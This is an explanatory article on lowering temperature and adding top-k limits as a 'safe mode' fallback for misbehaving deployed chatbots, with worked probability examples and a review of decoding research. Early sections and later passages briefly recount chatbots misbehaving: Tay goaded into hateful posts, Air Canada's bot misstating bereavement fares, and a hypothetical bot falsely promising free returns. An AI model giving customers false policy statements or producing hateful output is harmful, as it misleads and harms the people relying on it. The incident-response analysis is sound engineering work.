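# Lower temperature and top-k limits as a safe-mode fallback for deployed language models

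## What is a safe-mode fallback, and what does it change in a language model?

A safe-mode fallback is a restricted state that an operator switches on when a deployed system misbehaves, so the system can keep running with less risk while people look for the cause. For a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, one proposed fallback is to make the output less random. The operator lowers a number called the temperature, and may also limit the model to a short list of its most probable next words. Both are configuration changes and need no retraining.

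tianpan.co's *On-Call for AI Systems* (2026), a guide for engineers, opens with the sort of case in which someone might reach for this. A company's support chatbot has told 10,000 users that returns are free, permanently. No such policy exists. The servers are healthy, nobody has deployed new software, and no alarm has gone off.

The engineer on duty can switch the chatbot off. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its Twitter bot Tay within 24 hours, after users had goaded it into hateful posts, according to the *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a software-security organisation. But switching the bot off also takes the service away from customers whose ordinary questions it answers well. The engineer can instead swap in another model, which may never have been used with this company's prompts, or keep the same model online with restrictions. Lowering the temperature is about the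 easiest restriction to apply, but it is much less clear whether it would stop the bot from promising free returns.

### Safe mode and graceful degradation

Spacecraft engineers have long used safe modes. On 4 April 2025 NASA's Juno probe entered safe mode twice while flying past Jupiter, apparently because it was crossing the planet's radiation belts. According to JPL's *NASA’s Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025), the probe rebooted its computer, turned off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth. Its science instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby. Juno has entered safe mode unexpectedly four times since it reached Jupiter in 2016, and recovered full capability every time. The astronomer Sam Factor, quoted in Popular Science's *How ‘safe mode’ protects space telescopes like Hubble and TESS*, says safe mode preserves a telescope, and hopefully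 makes nothing worse, until ground controllers can fix the problem.

Safe mode is a form of graceful degradation, which means losing some function or quality after a fault instead of failing completely. TechTarget's *graceful degradation* gives the example of a house with a backup generator, which keeps the important appliances running in a power cut while the rest lose power. *Fail soft*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes a related idea, the selective shutdown of affected nonessential functions.

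Lowering a chatbot's temperature fits these definitions poorly. Juno's engineers made its safe mode safe by turning things off, and they knew beforehand what the probe would still be doing. A chatbot at low temperature still answers the same customers' questions with the same documents and tools, and only the way it chooses words changes. Calling this a "safe mode" largely assumes that it is safer, which still needs to be shown. In NASA's software handbook, the definition of a safe state also depends on the phase of the mission. Something similar probably applies to chatbots, since a setting that is harmless in a bot that gives opening hours could be a poor one for a bot that quotes refund terms.

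*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a paper on a large conversational assistant, describes a fallback closer to Juno's. When the assistant exceeds its step limit, issues an invalid tool call or receives inconsistent results, it falls back to "conservative generation over available context". This fallback restricts what the assistant may do, so it cannot invent actions or bypass safety routing. The system logs what triggered each fallback.

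A fallback also differs from a low temperature that a team sets once and leaves in place. Le, Pieper and McGarvey (2024) describe a permanent setting in *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety*. While designing a tool that drafts reports on software outages, their team at Datadog lowered the model's temperature, along with other parameters, to make false or irrelevant statements less likely. They did not measure the effect of temperature separately.

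A fallback, by contrast, starts in response to a trigger and should eventually end. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises that containment measures should be reversible. An engineer who makes the change during an incident also has far less time to test it than Datadog's designers had, which is a hazard. *The AI Incident Response Playbook* (tianpan.co, 2026) lists, among the common causes of bad output, a change to temperature or top-p (a related setting, explained below) that reached users without evaluation. An operator whose chatbot already runs at a temperature near zero also has almost no room to lower it.

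### How a model chooses its words

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This random drawing is called sampling. Each drawn token becomes part of the input for later steps, so one odd draw can make the rest of an answer go wrong.

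Suppose the support chatbot has written "You can return this item within" and the model gives the next token a 60% probability of being "30", 25% of being "14" and 10% of being "60". The remaining 5% is spread over tens of thousands of other tokens, which together are called the tail. Plain sampling picks each token according to its probability, so it picks one from the tail in about one conversation out of twenty.

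Four settings change that draw:

- **Greedy decoding** drops the draw altogether and always takes the most probable token, here "30".
- **Temperature** is the number by which the software divides the logits before it turns them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a value below 1 favours the likeliest tokens. At 0.5, "30" climbs from 60% to about 83%, "14" drops to about 14%, and the tail shrinks almost to nothing. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.
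- **Top-k** keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With k set to 2, "30" and "14" remain, at about 71% and 29%.
- **Top-p** keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9 all three numbers survive, because the first two reach only 85%.

Top-k and top-p are forms of truncation, which removes improbable tokens before one is sampled. A token outside the top k cannot be chosen at that step, whereas a low temperature only makes it very unlikely. Top-k also keeps the same number of tokens at every step, while top-p keeps fewer when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens and more when it is spread out.

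In this example, one token clearly leads, but ambiguous input can leave the logits almost flat, with many tokens scoring nearly alike. *Min-$k$ Sampling* (2026) describes this situation and proposes another truncation rule, with a safeguard that prevents it from leaving only one candidate when the logits are this flat. Greedy decoding has no such safeguard and takes the top token however small its lead.

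All these settings act after the model has computed its scores, so they can change only which of its existing candidates reaches the customer. They do not add or correct facts in the model, and they do not fix a faulty prompt or an outdated document that the operator's software has fed in.

### Two different faults

"Odd answers" can mean at least two things, and the settings affect them differently. One is hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or that the material given to the model does not support. OWASP cites Air Canada, whose customer-service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. Such an answer can look normal, so a customer would have to know the real policy to spot the error.

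An anomalous token is one that is plainly out of place in its context. For example, the support chatbot might write "Your refund will arrive within five рабочих days", with the Russian for "working" in the middle of an English sentence. Any reader can see that something has gone wrong, but the promise about the refund may still be true.

In a model that is otherwise working normally, the Russian word would have a very low probability at that step, so cutting off the tail of the distribution should tend to remove it. The false return policy may instead be the model's most probable output, which would make it a modal error. Suppose the company really allows 14 days, but the model favours "30" because so many other shops allow 30. Plain sampling would give the correct number in a quarter of conversations, while greedy decoding would give every customer the same false answer. Some hallucinations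 do come from an unlucky draw, and a lower temperature ought to help with those, but an engineer usually cannot tell from a single bad transcript which kind it is.

### Who recommends these settings

The most formal recommendation comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that works under the standards body OASIS. Its *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) lists "reduced temperature" as a containment measure, between input validation and content filtering. The entry applies only to the simplest category, a "basic LLM" without added memory, document retrieval or agent functions. For a model with memory, the group recommends resetting the memory, and for an agent, a model that acts through software tools, it recommends disabling the tools. The temperature entry gives no target value, reason or evidence, and it omits top-k. No government standard backs the recommendation.

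Guides by working engineers discuss temperature changes in a little more detail. For incidents in which safety filters fail or someone gets around them, a tianpan.co guide recommends a lower temperature and a tighter system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) as "temporary mitigations" during the investigation. For a decline in accuracy, it recommends going back to the last prompt that worked. A companion piece, *The AI On-Call Playbook* (2026), lists "change temperature" among the local repairs for a mild regression, in which the model itself has changed, often because its provider updated it without notice. The playbook does not specify whether to raise or lower the temperature. Lilly Tech Systems' *Incident Response for LLM Systems* (2026) mentions adjusting the temperature as one possible eventual fix, but for immediate containment it suggests a static reply, an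 earlier prompt, a different model, or less traffic to the affected feature.

The idea that operators need options short of a full shutdown goes back at least to *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which proposed a range of corrections for models already in use and discussed emergency shutdown separately. But plenty of incident guidance doesn't mention temperature. OWASP's containment lists include query limits, isolation and taking the model offline, but not temperature or top-k. An April 2026 Microsoft post on AI incident response suggests disabling a feature, filtering content or throttling access. GitLab's *AI Gateway* runbook for its engineers describes moving traffic to another model provider when one has an outage or degrades severely.

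None of the recommendations comes with a test of whether lowering the temperature works. None includes a top-k limit either, so an operator who combines the two settings is going beyond all of them. A practitioner writing for DZone argues that temperature zero hides the variation engineers see in testing but does nothing about the kind that breaks a live product. In the system the article describes, one model scored outputs at temperature zero. When the provider swapped the underlying model, the scores shifted, and greedy decoding produced the new scores as consistently as it had the old ones.

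That complaint is about whether less random output is safer, which the whole proposal depends on. There is some reason to think it is. *From Loops to Oops* (2024), a study of how language models behave when they are uncertain, found that random sampling reduces degenerate text such as loops but often increases hallucinations. Less randomness might then mean fewer false statements and more repetition, a tradeoff many operators would accept during an incident.

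If a model's answers become steadier and more uniform after an operator lowers the temperature, that says very little about whether they are correct. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracked models whose accuracy fell as a conversation went on, in some conditions within the first 20 turns. As the models failed, their replies became more alike and remained locally coherent. This result does not show that a low temperature causes errors.

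## What do a lower temperature and a top-k limit do to the output distribution?

Both settings change the model's next-token probabilities by simple arithmetic, so anyone can calculate their effect exactly without running a model. The calculation shows how rare an improbable token becomes, but whether the improbable tokens are the wrong ones depends on the model.

In the earlier example, the support chatbot's next-token probabilities after "You can return this item within" were 60% for "30", 25% for "14" and 10% for "60". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only two tokens share the remaining 5%, "7" with 4% and the Russian word "рабочих" with 1%.

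### Temperature raises every ratio to a power

Call the logit of token $i$ $z_i$. The function that turns logits into probabilities is called the softmax. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the total. With a temperature $T$ above 0, the formula is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $j$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Now divide one token's probability by another's. Both have the same denominator, which cancels:

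$$\frac{p_i(T)}{p_j(T)} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T} = \left(e^{z_i - z_j}\right)^{1/T} = \left(\frac{p_i(1)}{p_j(1)}\right)^{1/T}$$

A temperature of $T$ raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power $1/T$, so $T = 0.5$ squares every ratio. "30" goes from 60 times as likely as the Russian word to 3,600 times as likely. The ratio of "30" to "14" grows much less, from 2.4 to 5.76, because their probabilities were closer to begin with.

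A shortcut for computing the new probabilities is to raise each old one to the power $1/T$ and rescale. With $T = 0.5$, squaring 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 gives 0.36, 0.0625, 0.01, 0.0016 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.4342. Dividing by that total gives about 0.829, 0.144, 0.023, 0.0037 and 0.00023.

Tokens keep the same ranking at every positive temperature, as Sebastian Raschka points out in an online explainer on these settings. No token's probability reaches exactly zero, either. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software conventionally treats it as a request for greedy decoding. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, switches to greedy decoding at any temperature below 0.00001.

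How much an operator gains from lowering the temperature also depends on the starting temperature. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, lists defaults as of July 2026: 1.0 in the API references of OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.8 in llama.cpp (a program for running open models) and 0.6 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the temperature raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power of the old temperature divided by the new one. Going from 1.0 to 0.5 therefore squares the ratio, while going from 0.6 to 0.5 raises it only to the power 1.2, which would turn a ratio of 60 into about 136.

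### Top-k cuts and rescales

Let $V_k$ be the set of the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-k replaces the model's probabilities with

$$p_i^{(k)} = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in V_k} p_j} \quad \text{if } i \text{ is in } V_k, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With $k = 3$, the three probabilities kept in the example sum to 0.95, and dividing each by 0.95 gives 0.632, 0.263 and 0.105. The probabilities of "7" and the Russian word become zero. Setting $k = 1$ keeps only the top token, which is greedy decoding again, and setting $k$ to the vocabulary size changes nothing.

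Top-k does not change the relative probabilities of the tokens it keeps, so "30" is still 2.4 times as likely as "14". If the company's real limit is 14 days, top-k with $k = 3$ leaves the correct answer at about 26%, while a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 14%. The rescaling also makes any wrong token that survives slightly more likely, so the probability of a false promise of 60 days rises from 10% to 10.5%.

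An operator can combine a lower temperature with a top-k limit. The table gives each token's probability under several settings, and its last row gives the chance of drawing the Russian word at least once in 500 such steps.

| Next token | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | k = 3, T = 1 | k = 3, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30" | 0.600 | 0.721 | 0.829 | 0.987 | 0.632 | 0.832 |
| "14" | 0.250 | 0.206 | 0.144 | 0.012 | 0.263 | 0.145 |
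| "60" | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.00013 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| "7" | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.0037 | 0.0000013 | 0 | 0 |
| "рабочих" | 0.010 | 0.0021 | 0.00023 | 0.0000000013 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one "рабочих" in 500 steps | 99.3% | 65% | 11% | under 1 in a million | 0 | 0 |

### Small chances add up over a long reply

A token with a 1% chance at each step is likely to appear somewhere in a long reply, because the software draws a new token hundreds of times. If an unwanted token has probability $q$ at every step, the chance of drawing it at least once in $n$ steps is $1 - (1 - q)^n$. If all 500 steps of a reply had the example's distribution, plain sampling would put the Russian word into 99.3% of replies. A temperature of 0.5 would reduce that to about 11%, and top-k with $k = 3$ would reduce it to zero.

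Eleven percent is a big improvement, but if 10,000 customers each received such a reply, about 1,100 would still see the Russian word. At a temperature of 0.7, which sounds cautious, about 6,500 would see it.

Halving the temperature made the word about 43 times rarer at each step, so a reply 43 times as long has roughly the original risk of containing it. After 20,000 steps, the chance at $T = 0.5$ is back to 99%. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, can produce outputs of that length. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave theirs a budget of 32,000 tokens per problem.

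These figures assume that every step is alike, but real steps differ, and at many of them the model is nearly certain. The steps also depend on one another. Roush and colleagues view failure in long outputs as a buildup of small sampling errors, each of which pushes the model a bit further from familiar text until it cannot recover. If so, the first bad draw is worse than the formula suggests, because it makes later ones more likely.

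The example also put the whole 1% on a single token. Suppose instead that a thousand odd tokens share it equally, with 0.001% each. Plain sampling draws one of them as often as before. But setting $T = 0.5$ squares each probability separately, and after rescaling, the tokens' combined share falls to about 0.00002%, which is 43,000 times smaller than 1%. The chance of seeing any of them in 500 steps is then about 1 in 8,700, compared with 1 in 9 when one token held the full 1%. A lower temperature is therefore very effective against a tail spread thinly over many tokens, but much less effective against a single bad token with a noticeable probability. Top-k with $k = 3$ removes both, provided that three better tokens rank above them.

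### A fixed k fits some steps badly

That condition fails quite often. Suppose the chatbot has now written "within 30". The next token is almost certainly "days", so the distribution is peaked, with probabilities of 0.96 for "days", 0.02 for "day", 0.01 for "рабочих", and 0.006 and 0.004 for two others. The Russian word has the same 1% probability as in the earlier step, where top-k with $k = 3$ excluded it, but it now ranks third, so the same limit keeps it and rescaling raises its probability to 1.01%.

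In other places the distribution is flat. After "Thank you for your", the model might give 0.22 to "patience", 0.21 to "message", 0.20 to "order", 0.19 to "question" and 0.18 to "purchase". Top-k with $k = 3$ removes the last two, which hold 37% of the probability, but this doesn't make the output safer because all five words are fine.

Top-p handles both cases better. With $p = 0.9$, it keeps only "days" at the peaked step and all five words at the flat one.

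| Setting | Peaked step ("within 30 …") | Flat step ("Thank you for your …") |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.006, 0.004 | 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 0.970, 0.020, 0.010 | 0.349, 0.333, 0.317 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 1 | 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.9994, 0.0004, 0.0001, 0.00004, 0.00002 | 0.241, 0.219, 0.199, 0.180, 0.161 |

The effect of lowering the temperature also depends on how peaked the distribution is. It makes the Russian word about 90 times less likely at the peaked step and hardly changes anything at the flat step. This is some reason to lower the temperature as well when imposing a top-k limit, since doing so makes the bad tokens that a fixed $k$ lets through at peaked steps less likely.

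Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which introduced top-p, that no single $k$ suits every context. A small $k$ risks bland text when many words would fit, while a large $k$ lets in unsuitable tokens when few would, and rescaling then makes those tokens more likely. The paper also reported that the number of tokens holding most of the probability tends to range from one to a thousand. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a $k$ of 50 keeps 49 wrong answers after "2 + 2 =", while a $k$ of 5 excludes most foods after "I enjoy eating".

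Roush and colleagues counted how many tokens each rule kept while ten open models generated long texts at a temperature of 1. Top-p with $p = 0.9$ kept a median of two tokens. Top-k with $k = 50$ kept about 50 at every step by design, so at a typical step it kept dozens of tokens that top-p removed. But the mean for top-p was 73, because it keeps many low-probability tokens at uncertain steps. Of the two, only top-k gives an operator a hard ceiling on the number of candidates. Some systems apply both rules and keep only the tokens that pass both.

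Another rule, min-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. With the fraction set to 0.1, it keeps one token at the peaked step, all five at the flat step and three in the original example. Roush and colleagues found that min-p kept a median of one token at a temperature of 1.

A server may already apply limits like these by default. The llama.cpp server defaults to a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05, according to its Debian manual page, *LLAMA-SERVER(1)*. Setting $k$ to 40 during an incident would change nothing on a server with these defaults.

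### The order of the steps matters for top-p

Temperature never changes the ranking of tokens, and top-k selects tokens only by rank. Top-k therefore keeps the same tokens at any temperature, and the software can apply the two in either order with the same result. In the example, $k = 3$ and $T = 0.5$ give probabilities of 0.832, 0.145 and 0.023 both ways.

Top-p depends on the probabilities themselves, which temperature does change. Suppose $p = 0.9$ and $T = 0.5$ in the original example. If the software applies temperature first, "30" and "14" have probabilities of 0.829 and 0.144, which together exceed 0.9. Top-p then cuts everything else, leaving them with 0.852 and 0.148. If the software applies top-p first, the first two tokens total only 0.85, so "60" stays in and has a probability of 2.3% after the temperature step. The same configuration can therefore produce a promise of 60 days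 only when top-p is applied first.

Programs differ in whether they apply temperature before or after limiting the set of tokens. vLLM's documentation puts temperature before min-p, top-k and top-p. Hugging Face's Transformers library and the serving program SGLang also apply temperature first, as Roush and colleagues note, while llama.cpp applies it last by default. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026), a theoretical treatment of sampling rules, describes top-p as choosing the set first and then applying temperature within it, the same order as llama.cpp.

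If top-p is also on, lowering the temperature during an incident restricts the output more on vLLM than on llama.cpp. On vLLM, the lower temperature concentrates the probability, so top-p reaches its threshold sooner and keeps fewer tokens. On llama.cpp, the set of candidates stays the same and only their probabilities change.

Sometimes the set shrinks to a single token, and the step is no longer random. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) works out when this happens, as part of a study of why models get stuck repeating themselves, which is one of the drawbacks of these settings. Temperature alone never makes a token certain. Top-p with $p = 0.9$ does so once the token has a probability of at least 0.9, or at least 0.823 if a temperature of 0.7 is applied first. The same formula gives 0.75 for a temperature of 0.5. Both of these lower thresholds assume that one rival holds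 all the remaining probability. If several rivals share it, the leading token becomes certain at a lower probability. An operator who combines top-p with a seemingly moderate temperature may therefore be running greedy decoding at a large share of steps.

Top-k can also make top-p keep fewer tokens. llama.cpp applies top-k first and rescales the remaining probabilities before applying top-p, so the leading tokens enter the top-p step with higher probabilities. With $p = 0.88$, the original example needs three tokens to reach the threshold. After a top-k cut at 3, "30" and "14" have a combined probability of 0.895, so top-p keeps only those two.

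The order of temperature scaling and truncation matters far more above a temperature of 1. In tests by Roush and colleagues, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 before truncation increased the median number of tokens that top-p kept from 2 to about 90,000, because it took most of the vocabulary to reach 90% of the probability in the flattened distribution. The median for min-p rose from 1 to 14. A newer rule, top-nσ, keeps the same tokens at any temperature. It keeps those whose logits lie within $n$ standard deviations of the highest logit, and dividing all the logits by $T$ scales the gaps and the standard deviation by the same factor. These results are not a reason to worry about a safe mode, because it lowers the temperature. The order may make little practical difference in that range. When La Rosa reversed it for top-p and min-p at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, accuracy changed by at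 most 4 points.

### Likely tokens do not always make a likely text

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, does not always produce the most likely reply.

Suppose a customer asks whether an opened item can be returned, and the model starts its reply with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "No", it always finishes the same way. After "Yes", it has three equally likely endings. The single "No" reply then has a probability of 0.4, and each of the three "Yes" replies has a probability of 0.2. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step and can't revise earlier ones, so it starts with "Yes" and produces a reply half as probable as the "No" reply.

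Lowering the temperature to a value $T$ above zero does not generally produce the power distribution, which sharpens the distribution over whole replies by raising the probability of every complete text to the power $1/T$ and rescaling over all texts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that the two differ and calls the belief that they are the same a common misconception.

In the example, temperature sampling at $T = 0.5$ squares the total probability of "Yes", which gives 0.36, and that of "No", which gives 0.16. After rescaling, "No" falls from 40% to about 31%. Sharpening whole texts with the same exponent squares the probability of each reply separately and then adds the results. The three "Yes" replies contribute 0.04 each, or 0.12 together, while "No" still contributes 0.16, so "No" rises from 40% to about 57%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of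 "Yes" approaches 100% under temperature sampling and 0% under whole-text sharpening.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the difference to rescaling. Sharpening whole texts divides by one total at the end, whereas temperature sampling divides at every step by a new total that depends on what the model has written so far. Here the second-step total is 1 after "No" and one third after "Yes", because squaring three probabilities of one third gives three ninths, which add up to one third. Dividing by one third triples the weight of every "Yes" reply.

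Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derived the size of the gap for any two candidate tokens. It depends on how spread out the possible continuations of each token are, as measured by a quantity called Rényi entropy. Writing $\alpha$ for $1/T$, and $H_\alpha(a)$ for the entropy of the continuations after token $a$, the odds of $a$ over $b$ under whole-text sharpening equal the odds under temperature sampling multiplied by

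$$e^{(1-\alpha)\,(H_\alpha(a) - H_\alpha(b))}$$

When the continuations are equally likely, the entropy is the logarithm of their number, so it is $\log 1$ for "No" and $\log 3$ for "Yes". With $\alpha = 2$, the factor is 3, which matches the figures above. At a temperature of 0.25, it would be 27.

Real language allows far more than three endings. A follow-up to Karan and Du's work with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), proves that for any temperature below 1, the distributions from temperature sampling and whole-text sharpening can have almost no overlap, even for texts of two tokens. The proof uses a version of the "Yes" and "No" example with larger numbers. Suppose "No" starts at 9% with one ending, and "Yes" starts at 91% with 10,000 equally likely endings. At $T = 0.5$, temperature sampling gives "No" about 1% of the time, while whole-text sharpening gives it 99%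 of the time.

Low-temperature sampling and whole-text sharpening differ less towards the end of a reply. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that whole-text sharpening amounts to temperature sampling with a correction for what each token is likely to lead to, and that the two are identical on the last token because nothing follows it. In a support chat, the early tokens often state the decision, such as "Yes" or "No", and there a low temperature may pick an opening mainly because so many different replies begin with it.

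An operator cannot easily use whole-text sharpening instead. Computing it exactly would require summing the probabilities of every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly redrawing stretches of a draft and accepting or rejecting each new version based on the probability of the whole text. Tomihari and Sato note that even faster versions of this method need substantially more computation than ordinary sampling. They also prove that no low-compute adjustment to the next-token probabilities can reproduce whole-text sharpening without information about the continuations.

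It is also doubtful that an operator should want the most probable text. If the three "Yes" endings are three wordings of the same promise, the model gives yes a total probability of 60%, and whole-text sharpening lowers that probability only because it is split among more phrasings. In this case, temperature sampling better reflects which answer is more probable under the model. Holtzman and colleagues found an odder problem when they looked for high-probability continuations with beam search, which extends many partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. When the search kept 64 or more partial texts, two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, tended to stop immediately and produce no text.

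## Why expect fewer hallucinated or anomalous tokens, and where does the reasoning fail?

The case for the fallback rests on a claim about where errors come from. Set out as premises, it goes like this:

1. A model's probability estimates are least reliable in the tail, where thousands of tokens each get a little more probability than they should.
2. Hallucinated and anomalous tokens mostly come from the tail.
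3. One bad token can derail what the model writes after it.
4. So an operator who shrinks or removes the tail will see fewer errors.

The first premise has good support, and the third has some. Most of the disagreement about the fallback is over the second premise, which is true of some errors and false of others.

### Why the tail is suspect

The best-known evidence is from 2019, when Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens under each of several settings. Passages written with plain sampling often drifted into nonsense. In a news story about stranded whales, the model invented a word, "umidauda", apparently for a kind of bird. The researchers blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together get too much probability.

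They also measured perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. If the model's probabilities matched human writing, its samples would have about the same perplexity as human text. But the samples had a perplexity of 22.7, against 12.4 for human text, so plain sampling was picking unlikely tokens too often.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offered an explanation. In training, a model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so it pays to keep a little probability on every word. The paper therefore treats the model's distribution as a mixture:

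$$P_{\text{model}} = \lambda P_{\text{true}} + (1 - \lambda) Q$$

Here $Q$ is a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. Truncation is an attempt to undo the second term, which is why the title calls it desmoothing. With $\lambda$ at 0.8 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the uniform part adds about 0.0004 percentage points to each token's probability, but 20 points in total. Lowering the temperature works very well against a tail spread this thinly.

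Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is an idealisation. If all bad tokens come from $Q$, none can have a noticeable probability. They therefore advise against cutting probable words, and criticise top-p for doing so. For example, after "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with $p = 0.95$ removes every other continuation.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved a version of the first premise. Suppose the model never gives a token less than 95% of its true probability. Adding up those minimum amounts over all the tokens that could really come next shows that the model has put at least 95% of its probability on them. At most 5% is left over, so a token that should never appear can have at most 5%. Sampling only from tokens above 5% therefore excludes every such token. In general,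 if the model underestimates the logarithm of a token's probability by at most $\delta$, a threshold of

$$\tau = 1 - e^{-\delta}$$

is high enough.

The guarantee soon requires removing tokens with substantial probability. If the model may give a token as little as half its true probability, the threshold rises to 50%. In the returns example, with "30" at 60% and "14" at 25%, only "30" would remain. The guarantee doesn't cover temperature, which removes no tokens, and it covers top-k only at steps where all k tokens are above the threshold.

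"True" also has a special meaning in this proof. Finlayson and colleagues use the distribution that internet text comes from as a stand-in for the true distribution. Many online shops allow returns within 30 days, so "30" is a legitimate continuation by this standard, even if this particular shop allows 14. The proof is about text that nobody would write, so it applies much better to the Russian word in an English sentence than to a false refund policy.

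The same paper gives a reason to doubt that bad tokens stay in the tail. A language model computes the logits for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, about 700 to 1,200 in the models the researchers used. The logits therefore can't all vary independently, and raising one may push up others that should have stayed low. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. It can lift a poor token above a good one, and then no probability threshold, top-k limit or lower temperature can remove the poor token and keep the good one, because none of them changes the ranking.

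To get round this, the researchers used the model's output weights to work out which tokens might owe their probability to the bottleneck. Their method can reject a likely token and keep a less likely one. In pilot tests on GPT-2 at restrictive settings, it improved an automatic score of similarity to human text for all four model sizes, with the largest rising from 87.1 to 89.6. Human raters preferred it only slightly, by 48% to 47% at a restrictive setting and by 43% to 38% at a looser one. The raters also preferred restrictive output to loose output, by 50% to 42%, which is mild support for the fallback. But each rater saw only one text per setting, so the ratings could not reflect how similar the texts were to one another.

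All of these experiments used GPT-2 or simpler models, so they are best treated as historical evidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that newer models rarely produce plain nonsense. A current model that is working normally probably produces fewer nonsense words like "umidauda" for a lower temperature to remove.

### Too little randomness also failed

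Holtzman and colleagues are often cited for finding that the low-probability tail of a model's distribution is unreliable, but they also found that low temperatures and small values of k make text more repetitive. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times.

| Source of text | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|
| Human writing | 0.28% |
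| Plain sampling | 0.22% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 40, with T = 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |

The fourth row is close to the safe mode an operator might set up, and its repetition rate is about 32 times the human one. The same top-k limit without the lower temperature produced far less repetition. A temperature of 0.9 without top-k gave a rate of only 0.66%, but repetition increased severely at lower temperatures. Current models loop less than GPT-2 did, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to them.

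The researchers' explanation for this is more durable than their numbers. Human text is, on average, less probable under the model than text from beam search. They conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing keeps moving from predictable words to less predictable, more informative ones. If so, removing the tail of unlikely tokens is a good idea up to a point, but it doesn't follow that the most probable token is always best.

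### How one bad token spoils the rest

Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the third premise with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting what followed those four words in its training text. They mixed a uniform distribution into it. Once the model drew a word that had never followed the previous four, the next four-word history was also new, so it had no counts to use and sampled only from the uniform distribution. One sample goes from a medical description to "Hawkingû McK 400 ruled" within a few words.

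Modern models should cope better because they can apply what they learned from similar contexts, but they still have a milder form of the problem, called exposure bias. During training, a model always continues text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own output, including its mistakes. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that an early factual error makes later errors more likely because it moves the text away from anything the model saw in training.

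I̶t doesn't matter for this argument where the early error came from.

A false "30" that was the model's top choice causes later errors in the reply as readily as a false "60" from an unlucky draw. The third premise therefore implies that every early error does more harm, including those that a lower temperature makes more frequent.

### Who still recommends a low temperature

Recent papers still recommend low temperature for factual accuracy. Mohsin and colleagues write that temperatures of about 0.1 to 0.5 give repetitive, conservative text with high factual accuracy. For work that needs precision, they recommend combining a low temperature with document retrieval and strict verification. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), by Pesaranghader and Li of the Canadian bank CIBC, lists low temperature, top-k and top-p under "decoding control", one of five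 classes of remedy. In its example, a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris, though some consider Lyon a cultural capital" at a high temperature and "Paris." at a low one. This example illustrates the claim but doesn't test it, and the longer answer isn't really a hallucination.

Both papers also describe errors that a lower temperature or top-k limit can't prevent. When a fact is missing from the training data, Mohsin and colleagues model the false answer as the most probable one, so greedy decoding would pick it. Pesaranghader and Li warn of high-confidence hallucinations, in which the distribution is sharply peaked on a wrong answer.

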